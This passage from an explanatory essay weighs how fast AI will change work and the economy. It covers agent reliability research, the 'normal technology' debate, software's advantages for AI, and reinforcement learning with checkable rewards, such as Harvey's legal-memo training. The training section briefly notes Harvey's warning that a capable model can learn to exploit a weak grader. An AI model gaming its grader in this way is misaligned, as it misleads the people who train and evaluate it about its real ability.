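They argue that AI has greatly reduced the time spent on the middle layer but barely changed the time spent on the outer two. Both outer layers require an engineer to understand the system, which takes time however quickly the code is written. In his keynote, Narayanan estimated that the middle layer was perhaps a third of the work before AI. If so, making it instant would let a team finish at most 50 per cent more work in the same time, because the other two-thirds would take as long as before. Consistent with this, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, which followed 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, found that agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30 per cent more releases.

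Supervising agents is tiring as well. The developer Simon Willison has described being mentally exhausted by 11 in the morning. In SWE-chat, a collection of session logs that open-source programmers volunteered, only 44 per cent of the agents' code ended up in the programmers' saved work. When programmers accepted code without supervising or reviewing it, they introduced security flaws at nine times the rate of people working alone.

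The boundaries between the layers are less clear than the scheme suggests. Agents already write and run tests, which belong to delivery, and they can draft a specification. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that once AI can make a certain kind of decision, every competitor can get it made cheaply, so people move on to harder decisions that still set one firm apart. This is plausible as long as people remain better at some of those harder decisions. If AI came to judge customers' needs better than any product manager, only law or custom would keep the manager in the job. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, and say that societies can and should use liability and professional rules to keep people accountable.

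### The missing layoffs

If AI were replacing engineers, some company should by now have laid off many of them for that reason, but Narayanan and Kapoor found another explanation for each of the layoffs that made headlines in 2026. Block, a payments company, cut 4,000 jobs in February. Its founder, Jack Dorsey, attributed the cuts to AI, but the company had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. Snap cut about 1,000 jobs in April after an activist investor demanded savings. Intuit cut 3,000 in May while signing deals with AI companies, but its chief executive said the cuts had nothing to do with AI.

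People who expect the transformation to take decades also cite official filings. Since March 2025, New York State has asked companies that announce mass layoffs to tick a box if automation was a cause. More than 160 companies filed in the first year and none ticked it. By late May 2026, only the coffee company Nespresso had, and it accounted for 46 of about 25,000 laid-off workers. Companies report this themselves and may prefer not to tick the box, so the true share could be higher. But many employers seem to exaggerate AI's role in public. In one American survey, 59 per cent of hiring managers admitted they emphasised AI when explaining cuts or hiring freezes because it sounded better than a shortage of money.

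Layoffs may be the wrong thing to count, as Narayanan and Kapoor themselves point out. Firing people is expensive and loses knowledge that the firm needs to use AI well, so a company that wants fewer engineers can simply hire fewer. Economists at the Federal Reserve found that employment in software work is still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. Over three years, that gap would leave nearly 9 per cent fewer jobs than otherwise. Some of the missing employees may have started their own businesses, which the method cannot detect. The slowdown is still a real effect, and it falls on people looking for work, whom layoff figures leave out.

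Narayanan and Kapoor expect growing demand for software to make up for much of this. When farming became more productive, people's demand for food did not grow nearly as much, so most farm workers had to leave. But as each generation of programming tools made code cheaper, people found many more uses for it, and the number of American programmers rose from almost none around 1950 to millions. They see no sign that demand for code is close to a limit.

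### Radiologists and translators

Outside software, Narayanan's favourite cases are two occupations that many people expected to vanish. Geoffrey Hinton's failed prediction was about one of them, radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. Narayanan says that their numbers have grown even though they have adopted AI eagerly, partly because doctors order more scans when reading them becomes quicker and cheaper. Reading scans is also just one part of a radiologist's job.

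Translators are the harder test because their work begins and ends with text, and he says AI was close to human quality nearly a decade ago. Even so, he says, their employment has stayed roughly stable and official projections show it remaining so for the next decade, because there is no obvious limit to how much people might want translated.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, however, he and Kapoor had listed translators and copywriters among the few occupations with substantial job losses. Both statements could be true if the losses fell mainly on freelancers, or on particular languages and kinds of text, while total employment stayed stable. Total employment also doesn't measure pay, or how much of the day a translator now spends correcting a machine's draft. The two occupations show that AI can match people at a profession's central task for years without eliminating the profession, but they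 don't show how long this can continue. Handloom weaving in Britain survived for years after the invention of the power loom, and then collapsed.

### Why accurate agents are still hard to rely on

Adoption may be slow because people are reluctant to change their habits, or because they have tried AI agents and found them unreliable. To test the second explanation, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured reliability separately from accuracy in 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models ranged from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, from early 2024, to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, from 2026.

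The agents did two sets of tasks. The first was 165 problems from GAIA, a test for general assistants that involves browsing the web and handling files. The second came from τ-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, where an agent can change bookings and issue refunds. The team used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. They then calculated 12 measures in four groups.

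| Property | How the team tested it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Gave agents each task five times | Low in every model, with little improvement |
| Robustness | Reworded the instructions, changed data formats, made tools fail | Most models coped with failures and new formats; many still stumbled over rewording |
| Predictability | Asked agents how confident they were after each task | Confidence matched average success better in newer models, but on GAIA it became no better at separating right answers from wrong ones |
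| Operational safety | Had a language model look for broken rules and rate the harm | Far fewer violations in recent models; wrong charges and refunds were the most common |

Measuring consistency matters because agents with the same accuracy can differ in it. Suppose two agents each have an accuracy of 70 per cent. One always succeeds on the same 70 per cent of tasks, so a firm can give it those tasks and keep the rest for people. The other has a 30 per cent chance of failing at any task. The team's consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. The first agent scores 1 on every task, since p is always 1 or 0. The second, given enough attempts, scores (2 × 0.7 − 1)², or 0.16.

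Accuracy rose steeply over about 24 months, but according to Narayanan's summary, overall reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Nearly all of that gain came on the customer-service tasks.

This is the best evidence for the claim that better models are not automatically more dependable, but the headline number probably understates progress. It averages consistency, robustness and predictability but leaves out safety, which improved a great deal and which the team reported separately so that a good average could not hide a rare disaster. Most models were already near the top on two of the three robustness measures, so those scores could hardly rise. The consistency formula also gives a perfect score to an agent that fails every time, so a model that goes from always failing to succeeding half the time gets a lower consistency score even though it is more useful. The team also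 ran each model with simple software rather than in commercial products such as Claude Code, which it plans to test later.

The remaining unreliability matters less when people check the work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds nine times in ten and fails unpredictably can be a good assistant but an unacceptable replacement. Programmers adopted coding assistants early because they could review the output. An agent that issues refunds by itself can lose money through its mistakes. Narayanan concludes that, for now, an agent can have any two of three properties: being general-purpose, working without supervision, and handling high stakes. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a later survey, adds that agents that act on the outside world also need to be tested on whether people can control them and undo their mistakes.

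An agent that is always right is also consistent, so perfect accuracy would eliminate this problem. The team accepts this point but thinks current models are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks.

### The reply from the *AI 2027* camp

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes nearly every step of this argument, beginning with the speed of adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed to courts and hospitals, which mostly still use simple statistical formulas to predict reoffending or illness. The paper replies that these are the most cautious institutions, and that the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads. Doctors began asking ChatGPT about patients without waiting for their hospitals to buy anything, and in one survey 76 per cent of doctors had used it for clinical decisions. An AI agent takes instructions in ordinary language, so a lawyer can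 use it much like a paralegal. On this view, AI is easier to fit into existing work than the electric motor was, and seems to be the fastest-spreading technology ever.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that counting users exaggerates adoption. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it took up between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours. The two camps are partly measuring different stages, early adoption and later adaptation. A doctor who checks a treatment plan with a chatbot has adopted AI in an afternoon, but the hospital's staffing, record-keeping and legal duties haven't changed. The AI Futures Project's reply is stronger on who needs to adopt AI. It cares most about AI companies themselves, along with governments and armed forces. AI companies could automate their research without waiting for hospitals, and the resulting AI might then help remove other obstacles,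 for instance by persuading officials to cut red tape.

They also reject the lesson from self-driving cars. A teenager learns to drive in a few months of occasional practice, so the two decades spent on self-driving reflect how much data current AI needs, and future AI may need less. This is a good answer to the claim that the outside world sets a fixed limit on learning, but it explains less well how AI would learn a particular firm's unwritten habits before anyone there gave it access.

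### What the slow view depends on

Steve Newman, who writes the newsletter Second Thoughts, traces the dispute to whether AI improves mainly in the laboratory or through real use. In *Lab vs. Life* he notes that in *AI 2027* a company develops superintelligence almost entirely in the laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that researchers need lessons from each round of real use before they can make the next advance, so progress can go no faster than deployment. Their case for a slow transformation would fail if AI trained in the laboratory became so good at something like programming that the skill carried over to everything else, or if an early adopter, such as a daring start-up or a lightly regulated country, gained so much from AI that everyone else had to follow.

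Newman reduces all this to a prediction that no fast path leads to AI general and intelligent enough to break the pattern of earlier technologies, and a choice by people to stay in charge even when handing over control would be quicker and cheaper. The history of electricity is not very direct evidence for either, because factory owners never had the option of a motor that could redesign the factory. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes the related objection that AI's effects may well arrive gradually at first, but this would not show that AI is like earlier technologies.

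In his keynote, Narayanan defended the framework he shares with Kapoor "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement as an example. Yet he doubts that self-improvement alone would cause one. An AI that built its successor might produce a faster and cheaper model without producing one that thinks like a person, and neither kind of model would shorten a clinical trial. He and Kapoor have also written that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if self-improvement is achieved. Their exception covers the event on which the other side bases its forecast. Both sides expect slow change before that event, so observing it cannot show which side is right.

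In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement published in Asterisk in November 2025, the two sides agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrived. They defined this as systems that match the best people at virtually everything but work faster and more cheaply, and thought it would probably not arrive before 2029. The AI Futures Project has since brought its forecasts forward sharply, so the two sides now disagree about the next two years as well as the next ten. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed if anyone develops and deploys strong AGI within the decade. A model that outperformed every expert in a laboratory in 2027 would not meet that condition until people put it to work.

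## The case that the largest effects will stay in software

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to reach most of the economy eventually. Other people who are impressed by how well AI programs doubt that it will ever change the rest of life nearly as much. Their view comes in two forms, which require different evidence:

- In the strong form, AI cannot do the rest. It masters programming and perhaps a few similar subjects, then stops improving before it can do most other work.
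- In the weak form, AI can do the rest, or will learn to, but the rest changes little anyway. AI has a low ceiling, meaning that limits outside the AI itself restrict how much it can change, however capable it becomes.

An AI that could run a hospital ward as well as an experienced nurse would count heavily against the strong form but would not refute the weak form, because the law might forbid hospitals to use the AI, or the ward might still have too few people to lift and wash patients.

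### Six features that suit programming to AI

In *Coding Agents Are Outliers*, the software engineer Vivek Haldar argues that AI's success at programming is a poor guide to other fields, because programmers have several advantages that most workers lack. Other writers add a few more, bringing the total to six. Nursing is a useful contrast because it is skilled work with almost none of these advantages.

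A program consists entirely of written instructions, so a language model that writes the right ones has done the job. Nurses write too, but they also change dressings and notice when a patient turns pale. An AI that wrote perfect notes would save them time but leave that other work to them. The designer Jorge Arango calls coding "a very narrow use of language" and thinks software engineers generalise from it because they spend all day with their tools. He used to make computer images of buildings, and after one long project he began to look at his breakfast table and wonder how to simulate the light on it.

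Programmers have also published an enormous amount of their work. Haldar points out that this includes code reviews, debugging advice and accounts of what went wrong, so a model can learn how programmers work as well as what their code looks like. Nursing textbooks are public, but patients' records are confidential, and much of what experienced nurses know has never been written down, and they might struggle to explain it.

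Programmers also have automatic tests, which show within seconds or minutes whether a change has broken something, and version control, which records every change. These tools let an AI agent catch many of its own mistakes, and AI companies can train models by rewarding answers that pass the tests. Haidar (2026), in *The Scaffolding Under the Speed*, stresses that developers spent decades building these tools before coding agents existed. Hospitals have no automatic test for whether a nurse calmed a frightened patient, and a treatment's effects can take weeks to appear and can differ between patients.

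The people who build AI models are programmers, so if a new model gets worse at code, they notice the same day and have every reason to fix it. Haldar thinks no other field has this overlap between builders and users. Wolff says in *Engineering at AI Speed* that the team behind Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes most of its code with its own tool. A nurse who finds an AI tool clumsy has to tell the hospital, which then has to tell the supplier.

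Mistakes in code are usually easy to undo. Programmers can test a change before any customer sees it and restore the earlier version if they dislike the result, whereas a nurse cannot take back an injection. This advantage shrinks once people depend on the software, since restoring an earlier version does not undo a leak of customer records.

Finally, programming has few licensing rules. Anyone may write and sell an ordinary program, although software for aircraft and medical devices must meet strict standards. By contrast, nurses need a licence, and the law limits who may give which drugs.

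The first four features help explain why AI became good at programming before other work, so they are relevant to the strong form. The low stakes of mistakes and light licensing requirements affect whether people will let AI do a job it can do, so they matter more to the weak form. None of the six shows that other fields can never follow. Haldar says only that useful agents will be harder to build elsewhere, and that people in other fields should not take the success of coding agents as "a given".

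### Dourado's four industries

In *Heretical thoughts on AI* (2023), the economist Eli Dourado asked what would happen if AI changed "everything except the economy". He examined the economy industry by industry, starting with those large enough to affect total output. In four of them, he found that the main obstacles had little to do with a lack of intelligence. His examples describe American policy at the time.

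| Industry | What holds it back | Where he thought digital tools or AI might help |
|---|---|---|
| Housing | Local land-use rules, which depend on politics and personal trust | Perhaps construction robots, though he was sceptical |
| Energy | Years of permits, public opposition and lawsuits before anyone can build a solar farm, pipeline or mine | Finding resources; designing turbines and batteries |
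| Transport | Crew rules for freight trains, a ban on supersonic flight over land, very expensive subways | Designing cars and aircraft; ride-sharing |
| Health | Clinical trials, whose cost per patient had risen from $10,000 to $500,000 | Drugs that replace surgery; cheaper trials, if the industry reformed itself |

The four industries make up more than a third of American output, according to The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*. Media was the only industry Dourado felt sure AI would disrupt, and he estimated that it made up perhaps 2 per cent of the world economy.

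His argument concerns productivity, which is only one part of human life, so someone could accept all of it and still expect AI to change how people spend their evenings. As a child in Portugal in the late 1980s, he had two television channels and no internet. He guesses that he now has a million times more to watch and read, and he calls the difference life-changing, though he doubts that another millionfold increase would change his life at all. He also remembers watching a video clip over a dial-up connection in about 1998, at one frame per second, and deciding that online video would never work. He was wrong about that, but he thinks he would have been right to predict that online video would do little for economic growth.

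The Gradient adds examples of technology that works but isn't used. The London Underground pays its drivers close to twice the national median wage, although equipment that could partly or wholly replace them has existed for decades. The investor Marc Andreessen, generally a technology enthusiast, has said that AI is "already illegal for most of the economy". AI could even strengthen some obstacles. Someone who wants to stop a new housing block could use a chatbot to write a 1,000-page objection in five minutes, which an official would then have to answer.

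In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy (2025) guesses that perhaps 30 per cent of what slows the aviation industry down is work that AI could do. Manufacturers would still have to build prototypes, test them for thousands of hours, convince regulators and set up factories, so even perfect AI would speed the industry up only about 1.4 times. That looks small next to the industrial revolution, but he thinks it would transform aviation if combined with a modest improvement in fuel efficiency.

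The main weakness in Dourado's argument is the assumption that the rules are fixed. In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *Heretical thoughts on AI*, one commenter replied that restrictive rules matter when the economy grows by 2 or 3 per cent a year but would probably not matter much at 20 or 30 per cent. This is partly circular, because Dourado's four industries are such a large part of the economy that growth that fast would be hard to reach without them. Another commenter suggested using language models to write letters in support of new buildings and to argue for better laws, but acknowledged that opponents would use them too. Opponents have an advantage in planning disputes, because extra paperwork causes delay, which is often what they want.

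Changing the rules would not remove every obstacle either. *Why I think AI take off is relatively slow*, another Forum post, gives the example that if AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the pace of new medicine would depend on how fast regulators approved them. But it also lists obstacles other than regulation, including staff who hate AI and a shortage of energy.

### Gordon's precedent

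The main historical precedent for the software view comes from the economist Robert Gordon. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, he argues that the hundred years after 1870 changed American life more than any other century, mainly because of great inventions led by electricity and the internal combustion engine. Homes got electric light, running water and indoor bathrooms. Infant mortality fell from 22 per cent in 1890 to less than 1 per cent after 1950, and life expectancy at birth rose from 45 to 72 years.

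Gordon (2016) writes in *Perspectives on The Rise and Fall of American Growth* that after 1970 technology advanced mostly within "a narrow sphere of human activity": entertainment, communication, and the collection and processing of information. Progress in food, clothing, housing, transport, health and working conditions slowed. If AI follows the same pattern, it will greatly improve software while people live in much the same houses and travel at much the same speed.

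His productivity figures show the same slowdown. The table gives annual American growth. Its later figures for total factor productivity come from Daily Quiddity's *Tech Slowdown Threatens the American Dream* (2016), which quotes them from Gordon.

| Period | Output per hour | Total factor productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1890–1920 | 1.50% | Roughly a third of the 1920–70 rate |
| 1920–70 | 2.82% | 1.89% |
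| 1970–2014 | 1.62% | Roughly a third of the 1920–70 rate |
| *within it:* 1970–94 | – | 0.57% |
| *within it:* 1994–2004 | 2.26% | 1.03% |
| *within it:* 2004–14 | – | 0.40% |

Gordon attributes the burst of 1994–2004 to computers and the internet, which replaced paper, filing cabinets and typewriters. In *Off Its Pinnacle* (2016) he argues that most industries could make that change only once. By 2005 every office had flat screens and a connection to the web, and ten years later office work looked much the same. (Dourado thinks the burst had more to do with the opening of China's economy, which would leave computers with even less of the credit.)

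Gordon therefore left out 1994–2004 when he forecast growth for 2015–40. In the other years since 1970, output per hour had grown by 1.38 per cent a year. He subtracted 0.18 points because education was improving more slowly, and arrived at 1.20 per cent. At that rate, output per hour would be 35 per cent higher in 2040 than in 2015. He expected robots, AI and driverless vehicles to supply part of the increase.

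The economic historian Gregory Clark, whose work Gordon discusses, makes two observations that fit the software view well. The first is that services account for about 80 per cent of output, and many service jobs, such as cooking and cleaning, have changed so little that a worker from the fourteenth century could learn them quickly. The second is that more than 80 per cent of corporate spending on research and development takes place in industries that produce less than 5 per cent of output.

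Growth so far has beaten Gordon's forecast. Feng (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"), reports an estimate by Jason Furman, a former White House economist, that American output per hour has grown by an average of 2.1 per cent a year since the end of 2019. But AI does not explain much of the difference. Furman thinks it may have added about half a percentage point in total over those years, and Carollo and colleagues think the recent pickup probably began for reasons that predate the spread of generative AI. Professional forecasters have become more hopeful all the same. Their median forecast of productivity growth over the next ten years rose from 1.3 per cent in 2023 to 1.8 per cent in early 2026, according to Kishor (2026), in *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?*

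The statistics might also understate AI's early benefits, because measured productivity can dip while firms learn to use a new technology and rise only later, a pattern economists call a J-curve. In *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, Ma (2026) reports that one expert believes the United States has reached the rising part. Furman estimates that perhaps only a tenth of firms have worked out how to gain a lot from AI, and thinks that some others are still in the dip.

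Gordon's figures are good evidence that rapid change on screens does not imply equally rapid change elsewhere. They are less reliable as a forecast, because it is unclear why growth slowed. Jason Crawford (2020) compares Gordon's book to a murder mystery "in which the murderer is never caught". AI that produces ideas might help a great deal if growth slowed because inventors ran out of ideas as good as electricity, but much less if the cause was regulation or an ageing population.

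### How much recent defenders claim

Charles Pye, in *What if AI Eats Software and Then Stops*, comes closest to the strong form of this case. He thinks AI may do to programmers what the chainsaw did to lumberjacks. He expects AI progress to follow an S-curve, speeding up for a while and then leveling off, and says AI "will not learn to do everything". His evidence is that AI still struggles with driving, cooking and building things. He calls the limit "my belief" and assumes it for the sake of argument, because his main subject is where redundant programmers would go.

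Pye's answer is construction, teaching and health care, where costs have risen because workers' productivity has not. AI would explain to amateurs how to build their own houses and help train more doctors, while former programmers would teach children one at a time. So even in Pye's scenario, AI changes a good deal outside software by giving advice and sending talented people into other trades. He claims that people will still do the work in these fields, but the way they live could still change greatly.

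*On AI Coding and Its Discontents*, by the writer Cal Newport, makes a more limited claim from more evidence. Newport surveyed over 300 software developers in the winter of 2025–26, and most said they had moved from writing code to instructing AI agents. His essay doesn't explain how he chose them. The survey shows how quickly programming has changed but doesn't cover other occupations.

Newport bases his case for a narrow effect on the observation that almost every AI "breakthrough" since the summer of 2025 has been in code or mathematics, which have highly structured languages and plenty of specialised training data. He is describing what AI has done so far, and he does not say that it can never do the same in other fields. Mathematics is also outside software, although it shares several of software's advantages.

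He adds that even programmers have not yet worked out how to use AI well. A senior engineer wrote to him in January, delighted with Claude Code. Months later the engineer wrote again to say that features he had generated with it had crashed his company's product twice, and that his boss had threatened to fire him if it happened again. The engineer now writes most of his code by hand. Newport says he hears similar complaints from many others. Some developers who replied to the essay disagreed. Several had used agents to build new products that were running well, but one had redone most of the changes an agent made to a large, messy insurance system.

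The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, grant far more than Pye or Newport, since they think an explosion in AI's capabilities is already happening. But they call growth above 10 per cent a year "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years and consider 4 to 5 per cent more reasonable. They share the weak form's reasoning that economic limits will blunt the effect of very capable AI, but not its conclusion. An economy growing by 4.5 per cent a year nearly doubles in 15 years, compared with a gain of about 35 per cent at 2 per cent a year.

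Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) suggests that even with modest growth, AI might help researchers give people alive today several more decades of healthy life. A defender of the weak form therefore has to argue that health will also improve slowly, as Dourado does by pointing to the cost of trials.

### Software as an input, and whether its advantages can spread

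Almost every industry buys software, so a large improvement in software should benefit all of them. Pye himself notes that businesses spend a growing share of their money on software. Even if AI never laid a brick or examined a patient, cheap programming could help a builder schedule deliveries or a clinic manage appointments.

Gordon's history is a serious objection to this. Retailers, banks, hospitals and builders all adopted computers, but by his account most of them made a one-time gain and then changed little. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* makes a similar point about hardware. A desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people could use in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive, because people still have to do the work that computers can't. Cheaper code could still help where earlier software never reached, such as in small firms that couldn't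 afford a program of their own. But even free software would raise total output by only a limited amount if everything else cost as much as before.

A better reply to Gordon is that the computers in his account never did open-ended reasoning. They stored, calculated and transmitted information, and a person had to decide beforehand exactly what they should do. A spreadsheet could add up a hospital's budget but could not read a patient's complaint and suggest what to change. The slow growth after 1970 is therefore evidence about machines that lacked the ability now in question. That ability also matters for Clark's observation about research, because AI that can reason about any subject could work on construction or cleaning as readily as on computer chips.

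Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, agrees that AI automates something "fundamentally different" from what the personal computer did, but expects it to produce less growth. He argues that AI creates a bottleneck that earlier digital tools largely avoided. The engineer who wrote to Newport shows one way this could happen. An agent's code has to be checked, unlike a spreadsheet's addition, and he found it hard to understand code he had not written.

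AI companies could also try to reproduce software's advantages in other fields. *From Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering*, an unofficial digest of a talk by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, suggests that AI improves more slowly at tasks such as aesthetic judgement partly because the labs "haven't built the environments" where a model can practise and get a score. If so, AI is further ahead in programming than in other work partly because companies chose to invest there first.

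Arango thinks coding is unlike other uses of language, but he names law as a possible exception because lawyers also work with formal text. Yet Willison, in *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny's Podcast*, mentions a database that had reached 1,228 legal cases involving AI "hallucinations", or things that a model makes up. Companies can fix part of this problem, since a program could check whether a cited judgment exists, much as a test checks code. Checking whether legal advice was good is much harder because, as Haldar points out, this may only become clear when a case ends years later.

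Start-ups that build agents for lawyers or accountants try to make up for the shortage of written knowledge by working alongside experts and recording what they do. Haldar says there are no shortcuts. Haidar also warns that AI-generated workflows can miss local knowledge, and wants the people who use a process to have the authority to change it. The need to document expert knowledge makes progress outside software slower and more expensive, but AI could still enter a field after the five years it might take to document it.

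In software, mistakes are usually easy to undo and few jobs require a licence, and these conditions are harder to reproduce in other fields. A company can let AI practise on simulated patients, but it cannot make mistakes with real patients easy to undo, and only legislators can change who may give drugs. AI could therefore learn a great deal about nursing and still spend years advising nurses instead of replacing them.

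## Whether AI improves only where answers can be checked

People who think AI will master programming and then stop there usually point to how AI companies now train their models. The companies have models practise on tasks whose results can be judged quickly, cheaply and accurately. Code with tests and mathematical proofs can be judged this way, but a school policy can't. If models improve mainly where a machine can check their work, they may become superhuman in a few subjects and stay mediocre at most of what people do.

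### How a model learns from tests

Researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scores on its own attempts instead of from examples to copy. In an older version, people said which of two answers they preferred. In the newer one, as Mitra explains in *RLVR Beyond Math and Code*, a program decides whether the answer is correct. Suppose a company wants its model to get better at writing small programs, such as one that counts the working days between two dates. One common form of the training goes like this:

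1. The model writes eight attempts, which differ because it picks its words partly at random.
2. A program runs all eight against the same tests, including awkward cases such as leap years.
3. An attempt that passes every test scores 1, and any other scores 0. If two of the eight pass, the average is 0.25.
4. The training software subtracts the average from each score and divides by the standard deviation, here 0.43. Each success gets +1.73 and each failure −0.58.
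5. The software adjusts the model so that the steps in the successes become more likely and the steps in the failures less likely.
6. The cycle starts again with another problem, and continues through thousands of them.

Nobody has to read the code, so the company can run this loop day and night. But the model learns only from problems it can solve some of the time, because if all eight attempts fail or all eight pass, none is better than the average.

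Even then, each attempt teaches the model very little. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, the philosopher Toby Ord compares this training with the earlier stage, when a model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. GPT-3 chose among about 50,000 pieces, so each one could teach it up to about 15.6 bits of information (log₂ 50,000). A pass-or-fail mark provides at most one bit, and the model may have to write thousands or even millions of pieces before it gets one. If it passes only one attempt in a hundred, the mark provides about 0.08 bits on average.

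### The same method applied to a legal memo

Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, has tried to make legal work checkable in the way that tests make code checkable. *Open-Sourcing Harvey’s Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes 1,250 tasks from 24 areas of law. In one, an AI agent acts as a junior lawyer on the fictional $458 million purchase of a software company. A partner asks it to look for change-of-control clauses, which can alter a contract when a company gets a new owner, and to write a memo for the board. The agent gets a folder with eight important contracts and many other documents that may not matter.

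A memo can't be run like code to see whether it works, so experts wrote a list of 57 pass-or-fail criteria covering nine legal problems planted in the documents. One is whether the memo mentions that a certain licence stops being exclusive after the sale. A second AI model marks the memo against the list.

Harvey then used lists of this kind to train a model called Tenet on about 1,750 tasks. The reward for each attempt had this form, where *a* and *b* are weights:

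reward = *a* × (share of criteria met) + *b* × (number of legal problems solved) + a bonus for a perfect score

The training then followed the same steps as for code, with eight attempts at each task compared against one another. Tenet completed almost twice as many unfamiliar tasks as the model it started from, a gain of 9 percentage points. It also did much better on two legal tests from other companies. But its score on the hard part of a test of professional reasoning in law and finance rose only from 36.0 to 36.8 per cent, which could be chance.

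An earlier project gives a better idea of what such training teaches. In *Training a Legal Agent With Applied Compute*, Harvey reports that the share of criteria another model met rose from 85.3 to 91.3 per cent, and the share of tasks it completed perfectly rose from 5.9 to 12.6 per cent. Harvey attributed 243 of the newly met criteria to the model giving exact figures where it had once rounded or miscalculated, 185 to always saving a finished document, and 70 to no longer inventing facts. A client would care about all of these improvements, but they are also in the parts of a lawyer's work that are easiest to check.

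A list of 57 criteria gives the model more information than a single pass or fail, so the quality of the feedback and the effort needed to produce it are bigger problems than the amount. Experts have to write dozens of criteria for every task, and may leave out whatever they find hard to put into words. The AI judge also makes mistakes. When two of the strongest models marked the same work, they agreed on just over 95 per cent of criteria, and Harvey warns that a capable model can learn to exploit a weak grader. Above all, the list measures whether a memo looks right to an expert, and nobody finds out during training whether the client was wise to follow it.

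### Ord, Narayanan and Todd

Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that every capability it can measure, including "squishier" ones such as the quality of code, "has so far followed the same curve". Ord disputes this. He guesses that tasks without a ready check follow a different curve, which flattens out at a lower level. Consistent with Ord's view, the AI researcher Jason Wei has proposed a "verifier's law", which holds that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei expects AI to have a "jagged edge", much smarter at checkable tasks than at others.

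Narayanan makes the argument about creativity, which he calls "the epitome of an unverifiable task" in *What will be left for us to work on?* He thinks people don't understand their own creativity well enough to design a clear test of it. He also suggests that people think with a small stock of very flexible concepts and improve them while they work, which is why sleeping on a problem can help. Today's models can't do this, but they remember far more than any person, and he suspects that their larger memory hides this weakness in studies that compare them with people. He presents all of this as hypotheses that still need testing.

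Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, replies that people confuse AI being worse at a task with AI not improving at it. He thinks AI is only "a couple of years behind" on tasks that are hard to check. He argues that the usual training still works on these tasks but takes longer, and that some of what a model learns from checkable tasks carries over. He accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than other skills, though probably still fast. He thinks four more years of current trends would make AI superhuman at many hard-to-check tasks.

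Todd adds that it could happen much sooner if somebody found an algorithm that learned from fewer examples, and that the search for one is probably itself a checkable task, so it might take as little as a year. This is the weakest part of his case. Researchers could easily check whether a new algorithm learned chess from fewer games, but they would need a way to score judgement before they could check whether it learned good judgement from fewer examples.

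### A lower level or slower growth

METR's time horizon measure can help quantify the difference between lagging and failing to improve. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. On software and research tasks, it had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps every four months in 2024.

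METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the same measure to other kinds of work and found similar exponential growth. But when agents had to operate a computer through its screen, for example, their horizons were up to about 100 times shorter than in software. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* predicts that horizons for all economically valuable tasks will differ by several orders of magnitude.

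If AI's ability in another skill lags behind its ability in software but doubles equally fast, the time it needs to reach today's software level is the number of doublings in the gap multiplied by the doubling time. A 100-fold gap, for example, is about 6.6 doublings.

| How much shorter the horizon is | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.1 years | 1.9 years |
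| 100 times | 2.2 years | 3.9 years |
| 1,000 times | 3.3 years | 5.8 years |

Todd's "couple of years" is therefore about right for a 100-fold gap at the faster pace, but too optimistic for the larger gaps that METR expects in some areas. It also depends entirely on software and other skills improving at the same rate. If software doubled every four months and some other skill every twelve, then after two years software would have improved 64-fold and the other skill fourfold, making the gap 16 times wider. Ord's guess is harder to test than either case, because the data so far may not show whether a curve will flatten next year.

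Both sides can draw support from the same paper by Kwa and colleagues, which rated its tasks for "messiness", meaning features that make real work harder than a tidy test. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model completed more than 30 per cent of the messier half, and argues that this should have been the headline result. Success was lower on messy tasks, but chrisg777 notes in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that it had grown at a similar rate to success on tidy ones. These results cover only models up to early 2025, and even the messy tasks were mostly software tasks.

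### Judging arguments and choosing experiments

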